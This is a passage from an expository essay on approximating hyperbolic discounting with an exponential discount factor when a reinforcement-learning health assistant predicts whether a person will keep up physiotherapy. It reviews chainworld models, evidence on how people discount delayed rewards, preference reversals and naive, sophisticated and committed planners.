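# Approximating hyperbolic discounting with an exponential discount factor when an AI assistant predicts a person's choices

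## An assistant that predicts a person's choices

Physiotherapy takes effort now and brings benefits weeks or months later, and many people stop before the end of the course. An AI assistant that supports such a course, such as a phone app that can remind someone why recovery matters to them, has to predict when that person will give up, because a reminder helps only if it changes what they do next. The prediction depends on how the person weighs later rewards against immediate ones. Psychologists usually describe this weighing, called discounting, with a hyperbolic curve. People who build assistants usually use an exponential curve instead, because it makes planning much easier. How much harm this substitution does depends on the number that sets the exponential curve, called the discount factor, and on what the assistant does with its predictions.

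Giving up is common enough to be worth predicting. Martinsen, Østerås and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to in-person and app-based exercise*, followed 68 Norwegian patients with hip or knee osteoarthritis through six weeks of exercise. Of the 34 who got their programme through an app, 11 kept up at least two sessions a week; of the 34 who saw a physiotherapist, 23 did. Most of those who fell short stopped using the app after two or three weeks, though they may simply have learned the exercises by then, and an assistant that sees only app use cannot tell the difference. Among 760 adults in nine countries who joined a study of online home exercise in 2020, Yuki, Hespanhol and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of dropping out from a home tele-exercise programme*, counted 409 who left within eight weeks. (Leaving meant that they stopped answering the weekly questionnaires, which is again a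 proxy.)

The 2026 review *Machine Learning in Adapted Physical Activity* describes models that use activity logs, wearable sensors and weather data to estimate whether someone will attend a scheduled session. But the assistant cannot predict the effect of a reminder from such an estimate alone. It also needs an explanation of why the person is about to stop. The explanation considered here is that recovery is too far off for the person to give it much weight.

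### The person as a Markov decision process

The standard model of sequential choices is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations a person can be in. In physiotherapy, these are levels of progress, such as the current strength of the joint, plus two final states, recovery and having quit. The actions are what the person can do in each state, here doing the day's exercises or skipping them. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. For example, a session may strengthen the joint, and skipping one may weaken it. The rewards are numbers for how good or bad the person finds what happens, negative for a tedious session and positive for a working shoulder. The discount function sets how much a reward counts when it is t steps away.

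A policy specifies which action the person takes in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all rewards from that state on, each multiplied by its discount. An optimal policy maximizes this value, but it may not lead to recovery. If the person discounts later rewards heavily enough, the optimal policy is to quit, even though they say they want to recover.

The word "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design among the things that break this assumption. In physiotherapy, for example, Martinsen and colleagues found that patients who reported more fatigue at the start were less likely to keep up, so a state that records only joint strength leaves out something relevant.

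### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion, and a higher γ means more patience. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the reward by 1/(1+kt), where a higher discount parameter k means less patience. The values of γ and k depend on the length of a step: for the same preferences, halving the step length halves k and replaces γ with its square root.

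| Delay t | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.125 |

The two columns match for the first step and then diverge. At a delay of 7, the hyperbolic weight is sixteen times the exponential one. The exponential weight halves at every step, while the hyperbolic weight halves at the first step but falls by only an eighth between delays of 6 and 7. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) defines discounting as exponential when the proportional speed of decline is constant and hyperbolic when that speed falls. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an exponential factor of 1/(1+k), which also gives 0.5 for a person with k = 1.

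Quasi-hyperbolic, or β–δ, discounting gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward t ≥ 1 steps away a weight of βδ^t. When β is below 1, this reduces the weight of all delayed rewards by the same factor, in addition to the exponential decline with delay. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, David Laibson (1997) took this form from Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of altruism between generations because it approximates the hyperbola while keeping most of the exponential's mathematical convenience.

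### The assistant's own decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) introduces behaviour model reinforcement learning, the framework that most of what follows relies on. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards.) The framework nests the person's MDP inside the assistant's. The assistant can intervene by changing a parameter of the person's MDP, either raising γ or making the exercises less of a burden, or it can do nothing. It receives a reward when the person recovers, a penalty when they quit, and a smaller penalty for each intervention.

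*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same idea, gives the example of intervening on γ with a message telling the person that they will lose mobility later if they skip exercise today and regain it if they exercise. Another example is guiding the person through imagining a future event as if it were happening now. In both papers the effect lasts for one step, so the person decides with the raised γ today and returns to their usual γ tomorrow.

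The next state of the assistant's environment therefore depends on the probability that the person takes a certain action, given their state and the intervention, and the probability that this action leads to a certain new state. The first probability is the person's policy. So the person, including how they discount future rewards, is part of the assistant's environment, just as a floor's friction is part of a robot's. The assistant could in principle learn this environment by trial and error without a model of the person. But Nofshin and colleagues point out that such methods need thousands of interactions in robotics, whereas a health app gets tens to hundreds before the user loses interest. A small model of the person makes up for the missing data if it is roughly right.

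Their model, the chainworld, puts the levels of progress in a line with recovery at the end. A session moves the person up one level with probability p. Since one level may take several sessions, each level costs not γ but a smaller number, x = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The value of exercising until recovery, from n levels away, is then

G·x^n + B·(1 − x^n)/(1 − γ),

where G is the reward for recovery and B, a negative number, the burden of one session. Take γ = 0.9, p = 0.6, G = 10 and B = −1, and let quitting be worth nothing either way. The formula gives about 6.9 at one level from recovery, 0.1 at four levels and −1.4 at five. This person carries on unaided from four levels or fewer and gives up from five or more. Now let a reminder raise γ to 0.99 for the moment of decision. The value at five levels rises to about 1.2, so the reminder works there. At six levels it is still negative, and no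 reminder of this sort can help, because the expected burden of getting to the end is by then as large as the reward.

So the line falls into three stretches, where the person is too far from the goal for help to work, close enough for help to make a difference, or so close that they need no help. Nofshin and colleagues prove that an assistant's best policy in a chainworld always has this shape, although any of the stretches may be empty, and an assistant that incurs a large penalty for intervening may hold off even where intervening would work. They also prove the converse for any MDP that models a person, however complicated. If the best policy for an assistant facing that person has the three-stretch shape, then some chainworld leads to exactly the same policy.

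### When an error about the person matters

The converse, like the rest of the subject, depends on the definition of "AI equivalence". Two models of a person are AI equivalent if, once their states and actions are matched up, the assistant's optimal policy is the same for both in every state. The models may differ in their rewards and transition probabilities, and even in the behaviour they predict.

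An error in the assistant's model matters only when it changes what the assistant does, leading either to a missed intervention, where the assistant stays silent though it should have acted, or to an unnecessary one. Suppose the model predicts that a person will skip today's exercise session whatever the assistant does, when in fact they would exercise without a reminder. The prediction is wrong, but the assistant still does the right thing by staying silent. Now suppose the model correctly predicts that the person will skip the session, but wrongly implies that a reminder would be useless. The assistant then stays silent when it should have reminded them, even though it predicted today's behaviour correctly.

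Nofshin and colleagues used simulations to test how well their chainworld tolerates different kinds of error. When the simulated person's discount factor varied mildly from step to step, an assistant that planned with the chainworld scored −7.8 in the sixth episode, against −15.8 for the best of five alternatives (higher is better). When the discount factor varied widely, the advantage disappeared (−20.7 against −21.2). Getting the distance to recovery badly wrong did more harm (−35.8 against −24.5). These results are mildly encouraging for simplifying the discounting, but they are not evidence about people who discount hyperbolically, because a discount factor that varies around its average is a different kind of error from a discount curve with the wrong shape. The chainworld person discounts exponentially, and Nofshin and colleagues leave hyperbolic discounting to future work. The following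 year, Moore and colleagues examined whether some exponential discounter is AI equivalent, or close enough, to a given hyperbolic one.

The chainworld itself has not been psychologically validated, as its designers say. In *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, Nofshin (2025) reports that a first test of whether the framework improves people's behaviour, in language learning, is still under way.

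Other researchers have built assistants around other human failings. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the person has biased beliefs, and the assistant's transitions again combine the dynamics of the environment with those of the person's mind. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) replaces exponential discounting with a model by Kleinberg and Oren, in which someone with present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate, moves through a graph of tasks and quits when the next stretch seems to require too much effort. The planner removes distracting tasks from the graph or adds shortcuts to it, without changing the person's discounting.

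### Television or recovery

Moore and colleagues reduce the physiotherapy case to a choice between two end states, a goal with a larger reward and a nearer distractor with a smaller one. For the theory, they also ignore the burden of each session and assume that every action leads to its result with certainty, so only discounting can lead the person away from the goal. In the numerical example used throughout, the distractor is television, with a reward of 0.4, and the goal is recovery, with a reward of 1. Recovery is always three steps farther away than television. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step.

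| Where the person stands | Delay to television (pays 0.4) | Delay to recovery (pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Near state | 0 | 3 |
| Far state | 4 | 7 |

Delays are counted as in Moore and colleagues, where a reward that arrives on the next step has a delay of 0. By this count, television is one step away from the near state and recovery is four steps away. The far state differs only in that both are four steps further away. The assistant in this example can only send a reminder, which makes the person more farsighted for one step, and it has to decide in each state whether to send it.

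### Why the model is usually exponential

Exponential discounting is the default because it lets a program compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can come next. With a constant discount factor γ, the rewards from tomorrow onwards are worth γ times as much today as they will be tomorrow. This leads to the Bellman equation, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }. The best value in state s is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value of the next state s′. A program can start at the goal, where it knows the value, and work backwards one state at a time without comparing whole plans. Hyperbolic discounting does not allow this. With k = 1, today's weights on the rewards of the next three days are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Tomorrow the weights on those same rewards will be 1,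 1/2 and 1/3. The ratios of today's weights to tomorrow's are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so no single factor converts tomorrow's value into today's. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, show that the recursion works only if the discount over a long delay equals the product of the discounts over its parts. If the discount depends only on the length of the delay, then, under mild conditions, only the exponential form qualifies. Most of the tools of reinforcement learning assume the Bellman equation, and Tannira and Bettencourt observe that the field mostly treats the discount factor as a setting chosen for computational convenience. Psychologists have measured how people discount, but according to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), the two lines of work have had little connection.

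## How people discount delayed rewards

Most measurements of discounting come from questions such as whether a person would rather have $100 today or $150 in three months. By varying the amounts and delays, an experimenter can work out how much less the person values a reward when it comes later. The answers show fairly clearly that people do not treat money as an exponential discounter would. It is less clear that the hyperbola is the right replacement, or that a curve fitted to choices about money applies to exercise.

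### The case for the hyperbola

Green, Myerson and McFadden (1997), in *Rate of temporal discounting decreases with amount of reward*, had people choose between immediate and delayed hypothetical sums, with delayed sums of $100 to $100,000. Hyperbolas accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in value with delay. This good fit does not rule out an exponential, because the two curves look much alike over moderate delays, so they have to be compared directly. In most direct comparisons, including Myerson and Green (1995), the exponential fitted people's choices worse than the hyperbola. Mazur and Biondi (2009) reported the same for animals.

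The other classic evidence is that preferences can reverse when both rewards move further away. Many people prefer $100 today to $120 in a year, but prefer $120 in two years to $100 in one. An exponential discounter cannot have both preferences, because the extra year reduces the value of both sums by the same proportion. In 2014 Dai and Busemeyer asked 37 people to choose between two sums 30 days apart, with the sooner one 2 to 40 days away. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) reanalysed these choices in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*. People picked the larger sum more often when both sums were further away.

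Someone shows this pattern when they plan to exercise next week but watch television when next week comes. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior* describes how the good fits led George Ainslie to suggest hyperbolic discounting as a guiding principle of choice over time, and how others used it to explain why people abandon long-term plans for a reward that is available soon. By 2018, economists had largely stopped arguing over whether the exponential model was accurate. According to Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, the open question was which model best explains the departures from it.

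However, a discount curve measured on a single day does not show that anyone changes their mind later. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, takes the hyperbola with k = 0.1 per year and constructs an exponential discounter with exactly the same curve by giving each calendar year its own factor, from 0.91 for the first year and 0.92 for the second up to 0.94 for the sixth. This person never reverses a preference, because each calendar year keeps its factor as it gets closer. A hyperbolic discounter instead restarts the curve each day. To test directly whether people do this, an experimenter has to offer the same people the choice again once the sooner reward is near.

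### From answers to a value of k

Researchers usually measure k with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby, Petry and Bickel published in 1999. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller amount now ($11 to $80) or a larger amount ($25 to $85) after 7 to 186 days. A similar question might offer $40 today or $55 in 62 days. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent between the two when 40 = 55/(1 + 62k), which gives k = (55/40 − 1)/62, or about 0.006 per day. Choosing the $40 implies a higher k, and waiting implies a lower one. If a person takes the $40 but would wait 14 days for $60 rather than accept $25 today, the threshold for the second question is (60/25 − 1)/14 = 0.1, so their k lies between 0.006 and 0.1. Questions with thresholds between these values narrow the range further.

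An exponential discounter with a factor of about 0.995 per day is indifferent at the same point, so the first question alone cannot distinguish the two models. Their valuations differ at longer delays. For $100 a year from now, the hyperbola that passes through this point gives a present value of $31, and the exponential gives $15.

In practice, the whole questionnaire does little better than the single question. Ballard and colleagues fitted eleven models to three sets of choices and scored each model's predictive accuracy with the WAIC, where lower is better.

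| Choices | Sooner reward | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Best of eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 standard questions, 262 people | Immediate | 3,140 | 3,139 | 2,819 |
| 380 questions, 38 people | Immediate | 7,678 | 7,677 | 7,243 |
| 300 tailored questions, 37 people | Delayed | 10,083 | 9,606 | 7,289 |

The hyperbola clearly outperforms the exponential only in the last row, where both rewards are delayed and some questions directly test the effect of adding the same delay to both. The most widely used way of measuring k therefore provides almost no evidence that the hyperbola is the right curve. *New designs for research in delay discounting* (Doyle, Chen and Savani, 2011) gives a method for writing better questions, on which the exponential and hyperbolic parameters vary independently. In every row, some other model outperforms both curves. In the first and third rows, that model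 subtracts a penalty for delay from the value of the money instead of multiplying the value by a discount factor.

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) gives a rough idea of typical values of k. In that study, 645 adults answered online questions about hypothetical sums of $40 to $52 with delays of up to seven years. Fitting the β–δ form to their answers gave a monthly discount factor of about 0.96, and a β of 0.87 for answers that people felt sure of and 0.72 for the rest. With these estimates, $100 in a year is worth $53 or $44 today, which corresponds to a k of 0.0024 or 0.0035 per day. $100 in a month is worth $84 or $69, which corresponds to a k of 0.007 or 0.015. So k depends on the delay used to measure it, even within a single fitted curve.

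All these values are far below the k of 1 per step in the television example. At these values, a reward takes between two and fourteen months to lose half its value, while in the example it takes a single step. If a step is a day, the person in the example is far more impatient than people are about money. Some difference in this direction is plausible, since people discount sweets, soft drinks and beer more steeply than cash. A designer who needs a daily k for exercise cannot take it from a questionnaire about money.

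### How precise and how stable an estimate is

To test how well a set of questions measures k, Ballard and colleagues simulated answers from people with known parameters, then estimated the parameters from those answers. With the 27 standard questions, the true and estimated values correlated at only 0.33 to 0.51 for the exponential and hyperbolic models, so the estimates explained about a tenth to a quarter of the variance between people. With the 380 questions, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.98. But having more questions doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, which were poor with Dai and Busemeyer's 300 tailored questions. This may be because most people gave the same kind of answer at least 85 per cent of the time on two of the three subsets, and such answers contain little information.

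Data from the same 37 people can also be used to test whether a person's k is constant. Ballard and colleagues estimated k separately from three subsets of questions, each designed to bring out a different effect. Only one of the three pairs of estimates showed a credible correlation. They warn that noisy estimates could produce this result even if each person's true k were constant. But Green and colleagues found that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which is an independent reason to doubt that k is constant. One person thus has a different k for $100 than for $100,000, and presumably for a slightly looser shoulder than for a fully working one.

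Other results are more encouraging. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, by Lukinova, Wang and colleagues, reports the finding in its title. *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (2017) cites a study in which discounting at age 13 predicted education, income and mortality at 47. These findings are compatible with the poor precision of individual measurements, because noise averages out over a large group and a real relationship still shows. An assistant predicting one person's choices can't average out noise across people.

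### Money, effort and real waiting

Choices between earlier and later money are an odd way to measure patience. Someone who can borrow at 10 per cent a year should accept any delay that pays more than that, however impatient they are, and borrow if they want to spend now. Their choices would then reflect only the interest rate they face, not how they weigh the future. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, in *Measuring Time Preferences*, agree that factors other than time preference partly drive these choices.

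Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, collect replies to the objection that choices about delayed money reflect only interest rates. Some researchers hold that people consider each choice in isolation and never think of borrowing. Choices about money also predict behaviour outside the laboratory, such as saving, food choice and exercise, which would be strange if the objection were right. Enke and colleagues also found the hyperbolic pattern with food-delivery vouchers valid for a single week, which are hard to trade across time.

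Estimates of present bias also depend on how people are asked. In a convex time budget, people divide a sum between two dates instead of choosing one. In a 2021 review cited by Enke and colleagues, Imai and colleagues found that estimates of β for money from these experiments are often close to 1, meaning little or no present bias. Other economists have replaced money with tedious work, which people can't bank or borrow and which is much closer to a physiotherapy session. Most of these studies cover short periods, so they can detect extra weight on the present but reveal little about the long, flat tail that distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential.

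The evidence closest to an assistant's problem comes from a task in which people waited out the delays they chose. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, subjects chose between a small reward and one four times as large, with varying delays to each. If the small reward is delayed by one more second, an exponential discounter stays indifferent between the two when the large reward is also delayed by one more second, while a hyperbolic discounter stays indifferent when it is delayed by four more. The subjects' average was 1.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so on average they behaved almost exactly like exponential discounters. The delays had to fit inside an experimental session, so the result may not carry over to choices about weeks of exercise, but it is evidence against assuming that people discount hyperbolically whenever they make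 a series of choices.

### Rules of thumb

When people choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, they may not discount at all, but simply compare the numbers. *Money Earlier or Later* (Ericson, White and colleagues, 2015) proposes a model that adds up four comparisons: the difference between the two sums in dollars, the same difference as a proportion, the difference between the two dates in days, and that difference as a proportion. Without any discount curve, the model can predict that people become more patient as both dates move further away. With suitable weights, it predicts that someone choosing between $10 today and $20 tomorrow waits 68 per cent of the time. When the choice is between $10 in ten days and $20 in eleven, the figure rises to 72 per cent, because one day is now a small proportion of the delay.

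Ericson and colleagues tested their heuristic model on 1,000 people, each of whom made 25 hypothetical choices. They fitted every model to three quarters of the data, predicted the remaining quarter, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Their model and two other heuristic models each predicted the held-out choices better than exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting did.

Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. The original analysis had fitted one set of parameters to everybody and scored predictions by their average absolute error, a poor measure for models that predict probabilities. Wulff and van den Bos fitted each person separately, changed the rule that turns values into choices, and used a score that matched the fitting method and penalises confident mistakes. The discounting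 models then did better than the heuristic ones. The exponential model did surprisingly well, possibly because no delay exceeded six weeks. A heuristic still best described a substantial minority of people.

So the ranking of the models depends on technical decisions, and Wulff and van den Bos say that further changes might alter it again. The heuristic model has another drawback for a planning assistant, because Ericson and colleagues define it for a choice between two dated sums, and it assigns no value to a state that leads to a long series of further choices. An assistant could use it to predict answers to a questionnaire, but would have to extend it considerably to predict a person's choices during a course of physiotherapy.

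### Mistakes that look like hyperbolic discounting

Enke and colleagues suggest that people might give hyperbolic answers even if their underlying preferences were exponential, because working out what a delayed payment is worth is difficult. To test this, they removed the delay. People valued, for example, $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4 per cent and payable at once, instead of $50 payable in twelve months. The correct valuations in this task are exponential because each step shrinks the amount by the same percentage.

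People erred in the hyperbolic direction, marking the payment down too much for a few steps and too little for many. The yearly impatience implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay when the delays were real, and by 4.8 points (86 per cent as much) when the payments shrank without any delay. Fitting the β–δ form to the shrunken payments gave β = 0.85, which an economist would normally read as clear present bias, although the task involved no waiting. People who undervalued shrunken payments also tended to undervalue delayed ones (a correlation of 0.34).

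Two further results support the same conclusion. In the survey of 645 adults, impatience declined only a tenth as much in answers that people were sure of and gave consistently when asked again as it did in the other answers. When Enke and colleagues wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems that people had to solve under time pressure, the decline in impatience grew stronger.

The error account does not explain why implied yearly impatience fell by about 3 to 4 points when both payments were moved four to six months into the future, with the same gap between them. This shift did not grow with people's uncertainty or the question's difficulty, and it went in the opposite direction with shrunken payments. Enke and colleagues conclude that some present bias is real, but much smaller than the shape of the curve suggests.

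If they are right, a hyperbolic model fitted to money questions exaggerates how far a person's preferences will shift as the television gets closer, and an assistant that relies on it will expect too many reversals. We don't yet know whether the same errors affect exercise. People don't calculate a present value when they decide whether to exercise, but weighing a working shoulder against tonight's television is hardly easier, and Enke and colleagues suspect that their result extends beyond money. The cause also affects what a reminder should contain. In an earlier working paper, *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Such people may need a clear recommendation more than a vivid picture of recovery.

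Exponential discounting can also produce hyperbolic-looking choices without any arithmetic errors. *Variable time preference* shows that an exponential discounter whose discount factor varies at random can make choices that researchers had thought the exponential model could not explain.

### Planning with an uncertain k

How much this matters to an assistant depends on where the person's k lies relative to a threshold. In the near state of the television example, a hyperbolic person chooses recovery if 1/(1 + 3k) exceeds television's 0.4, which happens when k is below 0.5. Suppose the true k is 1. An assistant that estimates it at 3 is far off but still correctly predicts television. If it instead estimates k at 0.4, it wrongly predicts recovery, stays silent, and misses a chance to intervene. With correlations as low as those for the 27 standard questions, such wrong predictions will be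 common among people whose k is near 0.5.

A designer can reduce them by asking questions with thresholds close to the one that matters for the decision, which are more useful than questions spread over the whole range. Ballard and colleagues also point to hierarchical estimation, which pools information across people so that a new user's few answers are combined with everyone else's.

Better estimates of k don't correct errors in the shape of the discount curve. Moore and colleagues assume that the person discounts hyperbolically, and they count every departure from hyperbolic choices as the exponential model's mistake. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of substituting one curve for the other. But the hyperbola also approximates how people choose, so an assistant that reproduced it perfectly would still mispredict some of its users. In tasks like the one with real waiting, the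 exponential model might predict their choices better.

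## Why no single exponential factor reproduces preference reversals

The person in the television example changes their mind on the way to recovery. In the far state, television has a hyperbolic value of 0.4/(1 + 4) = 0.08 and recovery has a value of 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125, so the person heads for recovery. Four steps later, in the near state, the rewards and k are the same, but television is now worth 0.4 and recovery 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the person stops for television.

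An exponential discounter compares 0.4γ^4 with γ^7 in the far state. Dividing both by γ^4 gives 0.4 and γ^3, the same values it compares in the near state. So an exponential model predicts the same choice in both states, recovery if γ is above about 0.74 and television if it is below. Estimating γ more carefully doesn't help, because only a factor that varied from state to state could match both of the person's preferences.

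The reversal occurs for any k above 0.5, not only k = 1. When television is d steps away and recovery is d + 3 steps away, a hyperbolic person prefers recovery if d is greater than 2 − 1/k. With k above 0.5, the person therefore prefers recovery from far away and television close up, switching within the last two steps before television, however large k is. A person with k below 0.5 prefers recovery in every state.

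### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Preferences are time-consistent if the passage of time alone never changes how someone ranks two sequences of rewards. A discount function is time-consistent if and only if it is exponential. Skalse and Abate (2025) state this general result in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, and it goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

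Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1 and d(1) = γ. If discounting is exponential, d(t) = γ^t, and moving every reward n steps further away multiplies each value by γ^n, so their ranking stays the same. Conversely, consistent preferences require exponential discounting. The person is indifferent between an amount γ now and an amount 1 on the next step. If their preferences are consistent, they must stay indifferent when both amounts move n steps further away, so d(n + 1) = γ·d(n) for every n, which gives d(t) = γ^t. If the equation failed for some n, the person's preference would reverse for some immediate amount slightly larger or smaller than γ.

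The Bellman equation depends on the same property, so a designer who uses it for convenience has to model the person as someone whose preferences never reverse.

Strotz's result holds for discounting that depends only on the delay. In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter also allow the weights to change as the person ages. They prove that preferences are then consistent exactly when the weights at any later time are a constant multiple of the weights the person originally gave to the same dates. For example, someone who cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and about nothing after it is consistent, but someone who always cares only about the next two steps is not. In one of their examples, an agent of the second kind can collect a reward that grows a little with each step it waits. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next step, so it never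 collects it.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) notes that an exponential discounter's preferences can also reverse if their discount factor changes over time. With a γ of 0.8 in the far state and 0.7 in the near state, the person in the example would head for recovery but then stop for television.

### Three ways to plan when preferences change

Under hyperbolic discounting, the plan that is best when the rewards are far off is no longer best when they are near, so a model also has to specify how the person handles the change. A naive planner wrongly expects to keep their present preferences, a sophisticated planner foresees the change, and a committed planner sticks to their first plan. Exponential discounting doesn't require this extra assumption, because the person's best plan stays the same as the rewards get closer.

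Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe naive and sophisticated planners with one recursion:

Q(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here Q(s, a, d) is the present value of taking action a in state s after a delay of d steps, r(s, a) is the reward for doing so, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is the action that the person expects to take there. The two planners differ only in a′. A naive person expects to take the action with the highest Q(s′, a′, d + 1), which means judging later options by today's discounting. A sophisticated person expects to take the action with the highest Q(s′, a′, 0), because by then that step will be the present. Both set d to 0 when they actually act. (Evans and colleagues also make the choices slightly random, which the example here leaves out.)

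In the far state, a naive person evaluates the near-state choice at a delay of 4. They value the television at 0.08 and walking past it at 0.125, so they wrongly expect to walk past. A sophisticated person predicts that on arrival they will value these options at 0.4 and 0.25, so they correctly expect to stop. If there is no other route, both stop at the television.

A committed person, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, picks the plan with the highest value at the start and carries it out. From the far state, that plan leads past the television to recovery. But a committed person who starts in the near state stops for television, because its value there is 0.4 and recovery's is 0.25. What a committed person does in the near state therefore depends on where they started, so an assistant that observes only the current state can't always predict it.

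Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of planner behave identically under exponential discounting. A designer who uses the exponential model therefore doesn't have to decide which kind a user is. Skalse and Abate leave open which kind describes people best.

### A longer route around the television

We can add a second path from the far state that avoids the television and reaches recovery after a delay of 9 instead of 7. The person can't turn back once on this path. The path's value in the far state is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

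A naive person expects 0.125 from the short route, which is more than the longer route is worth to them, so they take the short route but stop for television. A sophisticated person knows they would stop for television, which makes the short route worth only 0.08 to them, so they take the longer one. A committed person takes the short route and reaches recovery.

| Person | Short route only | Both routes available |
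|---|---|---|
| Naive, k = 1 | Television | Television |
| Sophisticated, k = 1 | Television | Recovery by the longer route |
| Committed, k = 1 | Recovery | Recovery by the short route |
| Exponential, γ below 0.74 | Television | Television |
| Exponential, γ above 0.74 | Recovery | Recovery by the short route |

With a suitable γ, an exponential model can predict where the naive person ends up, but not what they want along the way. It can also predict where the committed person ends up if they start in the far state. No γ predicts the sophisticated person's choice when both routes are available. An exponential discounter never takes the longer route, because γ^9 is always less than γ^7. The sophisticated person would accept even a delay of 11 to avoid the television. Evans and colleagues use a similar case of someone taking a longer route to a café to avoid a doughnut shop. An assistant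 with an exponential model would have to treat such a detour as a mistake.

However, a sophisticated person can be difficult to model. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) take the standard approach and treat the problem as a game between the person's successive selves. A solution is a policy from which no present self gains by deviating, given that all later selves follow it. When the problem has no fixed end, such a policy may not exist unless the person can randomise, even if there are only finitely many states. Cao and Wang also construct a two-state example in which policy iteration, a common solution method, can alternate between two answers forever. Problems that must end within a fixed number of steps are easier, because Skalse and Abate show that they always have a sophisticated policy without randomisation.

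### Starting and then giving up

When a plan takes effort, reversals can make people start things they don't finish. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising on the next step has a value of −16, and enjoying the benefits on the step after that has a value of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person therefore buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership, and a committed person buys it and exercises.

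An exponential discounter who buys the membership won't give up unless something unexpected happens, such as a setback or the discovery that the sessions are duller than they thought. The value of the plan at the start is −1 + γV, where V is the value of the remaining steps once the person has the membership. If the plan is worth starting, V must be at least 1/γ, so continuing is worthwhile too. The same reasoning applies to any series of costs that leads to a reward.

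An exponential model can therefore explain the results from the Norwegian exercise app only through setbacks or new information. Most of the patients who fell short stopped after two or three weeks. A hyperbolic model can explain this without either, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, prove a similar result for tasks such as exercising for 30 hours within a month. In their model, the person receives a reward at the end if they have reached the target, and doing twice as much in one day takes more than twice the effort. The person discounts in the β–δ form and makes a new plan each day, like a naive planner. For each δ, there is a threshold for β below which some combinations of target and reward lead the person to start and then give up midway, and above which none do. Exponential discounters, for whom β is 1, never give up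 midway, whatever δ is.

For example, suppose a person must exercise for six hours over two days to earn a later reward of 28. The effort of exercising x hours in one day counts as x², β is 0.5 and δ is 1. On the first day, the person plans to do two hours that day and four the next. They value the total effort at 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12, which is less than the 14 at which they value the reward. On the second day, the effort of four hours counts as 16 and they still value the reward at only 14, so they quit.

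With the same quadratic cost, a δ of 0.95 and a longer period, Akagi and Kurashima's formulas give a threshold between 0.51 and 0.71. Akagi and Kurashima cite estimates of β from about 0.5 to 0.9, so only some people would be at risk of giving up midway. For someone with mild present bias, an exponential model would at least correctly predict that they finish what they start.

### Procrastination and deadlines

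*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose arrows are tasks with costs. At each node, the person counts the cost of the next task in full, multiplies all later costs by β, and takes the first step of the path with the lowest total. They don't anticipate that their preferences will change when they repeat this comparison at the next node. In a version with a reward at the end, they also multiply the reward by β, and they quit if the lowest total is greater than the discounted reward.

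A basic case of procrastination is George Akerlof's story about putting off sending a parcel. Suppose that sending it takes an effort of 10, each day of delay causes a loss of 1, and β is 1/2. Sending it today means a loss of 10, while sending it tomorrow seems to mean a loss of only 1 + 10/2 = 6. The person therefore waits a day and faces the same comparison the next morning.

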